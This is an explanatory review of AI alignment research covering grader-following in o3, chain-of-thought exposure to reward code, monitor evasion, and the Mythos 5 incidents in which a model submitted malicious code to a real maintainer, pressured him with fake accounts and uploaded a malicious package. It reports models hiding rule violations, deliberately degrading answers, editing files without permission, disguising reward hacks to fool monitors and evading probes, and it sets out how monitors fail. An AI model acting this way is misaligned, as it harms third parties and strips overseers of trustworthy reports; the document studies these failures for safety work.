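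It is unclear how far this result applies to normal training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company has deliberately produced misaligned models, but that small changes to its usual training don't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. The study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic accepts that this limits what it can infer about much more capable ones.

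### Whether o3 followed its grader

Safety tests have a more basic problem if a model has learned to do whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. Such a model will behave identically to one that does what its developers want wherever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader.

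Researchers generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader favours one harmless coding habit and users favour the opposite. One such habit is building a list with a compact expression instead of a loop. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then compared the two copies' code. The documents described only what the grader and the users preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no description of model behaviour to imitate.

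Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but models sometimes recognised this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Documents that gave only one party's preference didn't work either, because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

The researchers measured the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

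gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

R₁ is how often a coding habit appears when the model believes the grader favours it and users don't, and R₂ is how often it appears when the model believes the reverse. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over users'. Log-odds are useful because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further, even if the grader's preferences strongly influence the model.

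To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model anyone can download, each to please a different party. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each time.

They then applied it to checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European Union law. If the later checkpoints were simply reacting more strongly to whatever the documents said, all the gaps should have grown, so that explanation is unlikely.

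The change was much more striking in a test where the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one rewarded finishing the task and the other preferred honesty. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
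|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, its odds of breaking a promise rose by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

Before the researchers trained it on any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly nine times in ten. But the last column shows that when both checkpoints believed that honesty earned reward, the late one broke its promise less often. A developer whose tests made it obvious that she was grading honesty might therefore mistakenly conclude that the extra training had made the model more honest.

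Reading the reasoning might not have warned her either. On a separate set of tests, both checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their transcripts, so counting such remarks would have shown almost no change.

The o3 that OpenAI released also had safety training, unlike these checkpoints. The trend varied from test to test, and it comes from a single training run, so it can't show which part of the training caused it. Højmark and colleagues could make a better comparison with gpt-oss-120b, because they tested a version trained to reward-hack alongside the unmodified model. On average, the unmodified model shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, and the reward-hacking one shifted 86. The o3 result also fits the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that training on many tasks favours working out what will earn reward, although the o3 study didn't vary the range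 of tasks.

### Reasoning that the reward code could see

If a model takes its grader into account, the information available to the grader matters a great deal. Anthropic intended to keep its reward code from accessing the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to that code in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

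The effect depends on how the reward code used the reasoning. Code that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would give the same reward whatever the reasoning contained. But in some cases the code passed the reasoning to a preference model, which predicts which output people would prefer and could have scored the reasoning on how it read. Anthropic accepts that this would have put some training pressure on the reasoning, and says it does not know whether this significantly affected the final model's reasoning.

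Two of the company's tests are relevant but inconclusive. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not relying on a private code on those problems, though a paraphrase can't reveal what the original reasoning left out. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task undetected during its ordinary work. In runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with about zero for earlier models.

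The exposure may have contributed to that increase, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than the models before it. The same error had affected two of its predecessors, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so comparing it with them wouldn't isolate the cause. Anthropic would need to train a second Mythos Preview without the error to do that.

### A monitor under repeated attack

Anthropic also uses a monitor that reads training episodes and looks for reward hacking. In a test on realistic reward hacks, the monitor flagged about 90 per cent of them often enough that the company would have treated them as a severe problem. Researchers then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make the hacks harder to detect.

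When the model had one attempt to disguise each hack, detection rates fell by 1 to 60 per cent, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough for it to count as severe. The researchers then allowed up to 50 attempts over ten rounds and let the model read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40 per cent of the hacks fell below that threshold. The monitor therefore failed much more often against the kind of repeated search that training involves.

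Anthropic considers the harsher version of the test unrealistic because it doesn't train its models on this monitor's verdicts. It does change its training when its monitors find problems. To keep that from becoming a slower form of training on the monitor, it builds a separate test that recreates the problem, tries remedies against that test, and takes the training data for the remedy from a third source. It doesn't use the monitors in this process, so they can still serve as a fairly independent check afterwards.

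According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early versions of Mythos Preview in internal use broke a rule and then hid the violation in fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions. In one case, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. It then worked out its own answer and reasoned that its submission shouldn't be too accurate. In another, it edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the project's change history.

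Anthropic added training tasks that penalised several kinds of reckless behaviour, such as gaining access the user hadn't granted. These tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, so the model couldn't score higher by doing the same thing more discreetly. The company found no clear cover-ups in the final version.

That is encouraging, but such rare behaviour is hard to measure. Anthropic's monitoring had found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code. If the true rate were one in a million and the new training hadn't changed it, a perfect search of a million transcripts would still find none about 37 per cent of the time. The monitoring could also have missed less obvious cover-ups. When researchers examined the internal activity of the early versions, they found patterns associated with concealment, even where the text was ambiguous. Such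 evidence could help to rule out better-hidden cover-ups, provided that training hasn't targeted the internal activity as well.

### An attack on a real person

A more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring the hacking ability of a later model, Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

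In the worst of these incidents, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested whether a mistaken belief could explain the attack. In long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

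With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that attacking would be harmful and outside the rules. It still continued in 3 of 25 runs after they added a section telling it not to attack. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

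A developer who relied on such answers would have judged Mythos 5 far too favourably. The answers were mostly correct, but they did little to help her predict what the model would do in the middle of a task.

The model's reasoning was also unreliable. Mythos 5 often treated ordinary facts about the maintainer as signs of a simulation. In 90 per cent of its answers about whether he was real, it cited a file in his project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that he was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a task continue, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

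Anthropic found the same pattern in a separate incident during its own testing. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. The company then ran its newer monitors on the transcript. A monitor that reads reasoning after the event would have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

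This is a case of evasive transparency, but it isn't evidence that training against a filter caused the problem. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in some training transcripts, but this didn't become more common as training went on.

### Why newer Claude models attacked less

To find out how common such attacks were, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target, and the researchers checked whether the model would try to deliver malicious code to someone else. When a model didn't go through with an attack, they also noted why it stopped.

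| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
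| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate can reflect a model's limits rather than restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it ran into difficulties, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process, and it might have attacked more often with a higher limit.

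The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 look much better on both measures. They rarely or never attacked and usually gave the right reason for stopping, but they were also much more likely to recognise that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that the exercise might be such a test in only 2 per cent of runs, though it identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment.

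The formula for the measured rate shows roughly how much of the fall recognition could explain. Suppose Opus 5 never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognised 80 per cent of the exercises, its measured rate of 1 per cent would mean a rate of 5 per cent in the rest, still a large improvement on Mythos 5. If it recognised 98 per cent, the rate in the rest would be 50 per cent, hardly an improvement at all. Recognition can explain nearly the whole fall only if Opus 5 recognised almost every exercise.

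It is difficult to establish how many tests the model recognised. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and asking it afterwards may prompt a suspicion it didn't have before. Højmark and colleagues cite the training of Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

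Believing that the surroundings are simulated can have the opposite effect. A model may attack a target it thinks is fictional more readily than a real person, so the test may overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its figure of 32 per cent hard to interpret. AISI still recommends treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 made similar claims about people who turned out to be real. Models sometimes make these claims in ordinary work too, and OpenAI found them in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic.

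The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Those two newer models attacked in 1 per cent or fewer of AISI's exercises. In Anthropic's simulation, they did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

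Both tests found that the newer models did less harm, but neither can show why, because those models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways besides their safety training. Anthropic has some stronger evidence of a real improvement, because it varied the training itself rather than comparing finished models. When it added more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning, models showed less biased reasoning on a test that it had kept out of training. But that test did not cover attacks, and the models may have recognised it as a test as well.

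A stronger experiment would train two copies of a model that differ only in their safety training, then run both on exercises like AISI's. The safety training might still teach one copy to recognise tests. To control for this, researchers could suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the attacks return. Højmark and colleagues report that, in a similar intervention on Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

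The incidents were the closest thing to an independent check of alignment, because the targets were real and no tester had designed the situation to measure it. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Developers cannot responsibly recreate such incidents, so they have to learn from records of real use. A monitor that relies on the model's own account may miss the most important cases in those records.

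## The dispute over the malware comparison and over training on monitor signals

Aonzo and colleagues compare AI agents to malware because the evaluator and the evaluation tools are part of the agent's surroundings. An agent that can examine its surroundings can therefore find signs of the evaluator. Aonzo and colleagues think an agent could plausibly learn to tell tests from real use if it works over many steps, can explore its environment with tools, and benefits from appearing safe because of how developers select or release agents.

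The agent only has to work out whether it is in a test, and it can combine many weak clues to do so. If ten independent clues are each twice as likely to appear in a test as in real use, seeing all ten turns even odds into about a thousand to one in favour of a test. Real clues overlap, so they would count for less, but a tester who removes the most obvious one still leaves the others.

Most coding agents meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to judge, because a safe agent also benefits from appearing safe and can do so by working as usual. Recognising a test helps an agent only if it would otherwise do something the evaluator penalises. Aonzo and colleagues say that agents are not inherently malicious unless trained to be, but think an agent might still act harmfully if this helped it to finish a task or avoid modification. They count as evasion any behaviour that depends on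 recognising a test and so makes the test unrepresentative, whether or not the behaviour is malicious.

### Where malware and AI agents differ

A malware author wants to do harm, so he changes how his program looks but not what it does. Training can change what a model does as well as how its behaviour looks. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the same training method produced a mostly honest model with one detector setting and a habitually dishonest one with another. The history of malware is little help in predicting how often training will produce the honest model.

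The malware comparison applies better to the person reading the logs. Aonzo and colleagues note that many actions are harmless in one context and harmful in another. A program that uploads files to a cloud folder may be making a backup or stealing data. An agent that suppresses an alert may be dismissing a false alarm or hiding a break-in. The log can look the same in both cases, even if nobody intended any harm.

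Developers also have far more control over an agent than antivirus companies have over a malware author. They can inspect the agent's internal activity, change its training data, go back to an earlier version or start again. But this control also brings a risk, because training on a monitor's verdict changes the agent directly, whereas a malware author has to find out that a scanner catches his program and then rewrite it.

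*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?*, a 2025 post, compares training on a monitor's signals to natural selection. Training against the monitor removes the misbehaviour it catches, training for new abilities produces more, and the cycle repeats. The post proposes running safety evaluations on the model as it was before it was trained on the monitor. These would reveal faults the model already had at that point but miss any that appeared later.

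Training also provides a large number of attempts. Eset counted tens of thousands of variants of one malware family in a week, while Wong and colleagues' small experiment involved about 102,000 individually scored attempts per run. The post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* considers a monitor so good that only one attempt in 10,000 is a lie it misses. Such a lie would turn up about ten times in one of Wong and colleagues' runs. The post argues that reinforcement learning can find much rarer things. After such training, a model may make a mathematical discovery in one try that it would not have made in 10,000 tries before.

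A model that finds a disguise during training won't necessarily learn to use it. Ten successes in 100,000 attempts change the model only slightly at first, and honest attempts may score just as well. But if partial disguises also score better, the model could learn a complete one gradually.

Another difference is that a model may behave worse in a test than outside it, which malware rarely does. Evasive malware behaves better when tested, whereas a model that attacks people it takes to be simulated, as Claude Mythos 5 did, might not attack people it takes to be real.

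Much of the practical advice from Aonzo and colleagues is useful whether or not the agent is malicious. They recommend running the same tasks with different tools, logging and response times, and reporting the worst result. They also suggest giving agents realistic systems that block irreversible actions, watching for agents that probe their environment, and repeating audits at unpredictable times after release. Blocking irreversible actions could have stopped Mythos 5's code from reaching the maintainer, whatever the model believed about him.

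### The case for keeping monitors out of training

When a monitor finds misbehaviour, the developer must decide whether to train on its verdict. The best-known rule against doing so comes from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output X by a method M, and the developer uses a technique T to analyse M. Under his rule, she may train on X but never on M or T, because T is how she learns that the model is misbehaving. If she trains on T, the model learns to defeat it, and she loses that information when she needs it most.

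Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, defends a looser rule in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. He sees no strong principled reason to allow training on behaviour but not on reasoning, since good behaviour in training is itself only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. He mainly wants developers to hold out at least one test and never train on it or on anything remotely similar. He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate for that test.

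John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose views the same post discusses, is stricter than either. He objects even to training on outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. He would rather learn to read a model's internal concepts and write the intended goal into the model directly. The post's author doubts that anyone can do this, and adds that a model still learning after release might overwrite the goal anyway.

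Holding out a test is difficult in practice. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model's reasoning can start to look safer even if developers train only on its outputs. Accidents also happen repeatedly. Redwood Research notes that before the error affecting Mythos Preview came to light, Anthropic had found a different one that exposed some of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because the company was unclear about whether to avoid this.

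It can also be hard to tell whether such an accident did any damage. OpenAI found that a grader with access to the reasoning had scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers what could happen if the model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1 per cent of those attempts and the grader penalised only these. They would make up 15 in every million training attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which seems to be a slip.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed as informative as before, so its overall monitorability score wouldn't change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

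The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends making the monitorability of reasoning a key metric in decisions about development and release. This would give companies a reason to protect monitorability. But a company that keeps adjusting its training until the score is high enough is optimising for the score, and would need another way to check whether the reasoning can still be monitored.

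### How much training would have to help

Holding every monitor out of training is also a risk, because the developer leaves known misbehaviour in the model. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* offers a way to compare the risks. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers and strong schemers. Schemers hide their misaligned aims, and the monitor catches only the weak ones.

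Let A, W and S be the chances of getting each kind without training on the monitor. If such training eliminates weak schemers and has no other effect, the chance of a strong schemer becomes

S′ = S / (A + S)

With chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the chance of an aligned model rises to 86 per cent, but the chance of a strong schemer also rises, from 10 to 14 per cent. To reduce it, the training must also favour aligned models over strong schemers. Let R be the factor by which the training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The chance of a strong schemer falls only if

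R > 1 + W/A

In this example R has to exceed 1.5. If the monitor had found more schemers, so that W was 60 per cent and A only 30, R would have to exceed 3. Frequent detections are therefore a reason for more caution about training, although they also supply more examples to train on. MacDermott assumes that a small change is enough to get a misaligned model past the test. If so, all the weak schemers in the first example would turn into strong ones, leaving 60 per cent aligned models and 40 per cent strong schemers, and R would be only 0.25.

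Even when R is 1, the chance of getting any schemer falls from 40 to 14 per cent. Whether that reduction is worth a few more strong schemers depends on how the developer uses the model after release. A developer who keeps the monitor running can catch weak schemers later, but one who is about to give the model important work without supervision has to worry about both kinds.

Nobody can measure R reliably yet. The post suggests training against some monitors and testing with others that seem unrelated. A commenter objected that there aren't enough unrelated monitors, and that companies have an incentive to claim success once the most obvious measure looks clean. The author replied that training still makes sense for common, individually minor failures, such as a model deliberately underperforming, because a developer gains little by watching the same failure repeatedly.

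### The case for training on some monitors

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of models, defends research on training with models' internal activity in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises for some proxy for good behaviour, so it is inconsistent to accept proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internal activity without evidence that the two differ. Internal activity may also make some things easier to specify, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda isn't sure that developers would lose a valuable test by training on internal activity, because he doesn't yet trust any lie detector based on it.

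Bronson Schoen, who led the work on covert actions at OpenAI and Apollo Research, replied that training on internal activity does differ from training on behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning that led to it, and then the internal activity behind that reasoning. If she trains on the internal activity and the bad signs disappear, she has nothing left to check. He also expects companies to use any helpful method until someone proves that it causes concealment, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that there are many ways to test internal activity, so if one probe stops working, a different kind of probe or a probe for a different concept may still work. He also thinks outside researchers could easily find out whether a method causes concealment.

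Nanda is more worried about developers who retrain a probe every so often during training. A model trained against one new probe after another may become hard for any probe to read, whereas a developer who trained against a single fixed probe could probably build a new one afterwards. He expected regular retraining to work better as a training method, which would make it tempting, but there is little sign so far that it does. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, found that retraining the probe made no substantial difference to how often models ended up honest.

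He also thought frontier companies were unlikely to adopt such methods soon, because their training systems are hard to change. One commenter estimated the work would take a few days at most. By July, Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity, was offering a private test version of a training platform. It had used the platform to reproduce a method that rewards models according to probes.

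Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, agrees with Mowshowitz in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without the same problem. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. If the bad feeling could rewrite the belief, they would soon convince themselves that the friend was fine. Byrnes argues that the feeling instead changes what they want, while their beliefs continue to depend on evidence.

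A few days later he added a correction. If an AI built this way happens to try a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the alarm, the reward will make it repeat the plan. The reward may also reinforce partly deceptive plans that gradually lead the AI to a fully deceptive one. He still thinks the design is safer, since the reward can't directly create a deceptive plan that doesn't already exist. Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires. One commenter suggested applying these rewards only to the parameters responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether such parameters exist.

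*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more optimistic about current methods. It argues that developers already train language models on proxies, mainly human or AI judgements of their outputs, and that the models are fairly well aligned as a result. The post appeared in April 2026, before the Mythos 5 incidents, which make this claim harder to accept. It recommends training on several monitors with different weaknesses and keeping others for evaluation. It also advises against simply penalising the misbehaviour a monitor finds. The developer could instead fix the task that allowed it, or work out a general principle that rules it out and train the model to reason from that principle.

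The author even suggests that training on all the monitors might be acceptable if they are diverse enough. A commenter replied that only a held-out test can show whether training has produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour, and that giving up that test should be an emergency measure. The author answered that parents don't usually leave some good behaviour untaught just to test their children on it later. That is true, but parents see their children in many situations they never prepared them for, which amounts to a held-out test.

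### Whether monitors fail together

Apart from Wentworth, these writers mostly agree that a developer may train on some signals as long as she keeps a reliable test. They disagree about whether a test stays reliable after she trains on a different signal. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 post by a researcher at the group Aether, distinguishes two ways monitors can be correlated. Two monitors may have the same blind spots from the start, or training against one may make the other worse.

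A second monitor is less useful if it shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of misbehaviour. Together they miss 1 per cent if they fail independently, but 10 per cent if they have the same blind spots. Suppose also that training against the first monitor leaves only the misbehaviour it misses. The second will then catch 90 per cent of what remains if the monitors fail independently and none if they have the same blind spots, even though its true positive rate before training was 90 per cent in both cases.

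According to the July post, probes are safer to train on than reasoning monitors because a developer can hold out probes that use different data or layers of the model, and can build new ones after training. But if training moves a harmful plan out of the written reasoning, no reasoning monitor will find it. People also rely on reading the reasoning themselves, which they could never do directly with the model's internal activity.

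The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives some support to this view. For a single attempt, the usual update to the model is

update = a × ∇ log π(output)

Here ∇ log π(output) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that output more likely, and a is how far the attempt scored above or below average. The probe's penalty affects only a. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that training puts no direct pressure on the model to produce the same output with internal activity that looks more innocent. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that this is misleading, because training will still reinforce any deceptive output that escapes the probe, along with the internal activity that produced it. The two claims are compatible, since the objection describes a different route to disguise from the one the proof rules out.

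Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments show that a probe can also stop working when nobody trains against it. They trained models to write short Python functions, with one test case visible and a penalty for long answers, so a program that just stored the expected result scored best. They used no probe in training. Before training, general deception probes scored about 0.99 at distinguishing cheating from honest programs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Afterwards, they scored between 0.38 and 0.66. The models had also become more likely to describe storing the answer as acceptable, which suggests that they no longer represented it internally as deception.

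A new probe trained on examples of this particular cheat still detected it perfectly, so the information needed to detect it was still there. But a developer can build such a probe only for a cheat she already knows about. Holding out a general deception probe may not be enough either, since ordinary training can make it unreliable. Adding a penalty based on a probe didn't make the change any larger in these experiments.

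Other evidence suggests that some pairs of monitors fail in different ways. In an Anthropic experiment that the April post describes, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden weaknesses into code. The model used its reasoning to plan subtler weaknesses when a monitor read only the code, and argued that the code was harmless when a monitor also read the reasoning. When both monitors were used, it could no longer use its reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the second one. However, Sonnet 3.7 is far weaker than current models, and a model that plans better might fool both monitors.

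### Whether honesty is easier to learn than disguise

Nanda's best reason for optimism is that training tends to take the easiest route. A monitor has to withstand a great deal of pressure if a model can score well only by getting past it. If the model can also score well by behaving honestly, it is enough for disguise to be harder to learn than honesty. Kleinberg and Raghavan's κ expresses the same idea for a student choosing between studying and cheating.

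The July post uses this to explain why experiments with probes have had such different results. In one study, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe missed, so the models couldn't earn the reward by being honest. They learned to evade the probe. When the researchers ran identical text through the original and trained models, about 30 per cent of the evasion remained, so the models' internal activity had changed as well as their wording.

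Prasad and colleagues used probes to discourage invented facts. Honesty is easy in this task, because a model can admit when it doesn't know something. The trained model, combined with a system of probes that checked its answers, was 58 per cent less likely to invent facts, and the probes still worked after training. As a precaution, the researchers ran the probes on an unchanged copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by altering its own internal activity.

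Taufeeque and colleagues' coding tasks fall somewhere in between. When they penalised models for triggering a deception probe, some models learned to present stored answers as good engineering or to bury them in irrelevant text. Some cheated in the part of the answer that counted towards the score and then admitted it. Stronger penalties, both for triggering the probe and for moving away from the original model, made honest results much more likely. For all four models in the study, strong enough penalties produced honest versions that solved as many problems as versions trained with no incentive to cheat.

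The easiest route also depends on what the monitor can see. The commenter Josh Levy pointed out that in OpenAI's experiment with penalties for suspicious reasoning, the monitor couldn't see the model's actions, so the model only had to change its written reasoning. If the monitor had also read the code, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places. The April post cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues with a similar prediction. They found that rewarding certain reasoning makes a model harder to monitor when that reward conflicts with the reward for the output, as when cheating earns a high score but the model must not mention it.

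The critic of detached probes replies that Taufeeque and colleagues trained their models too briefly, and that longer training would produce disguises that don't appear in short runs. Nobody has yet settled this with a long run. According to the July post, researchers also haven't tested probe penalties on tasks where honest solutions are much harder to find than in these coding problems. Frontier developers need such tasks to teach their models new abilities, because a model learns little from problems it can already solve. On those tasks, a model may find a way to cheat long before it finds an honest solution.
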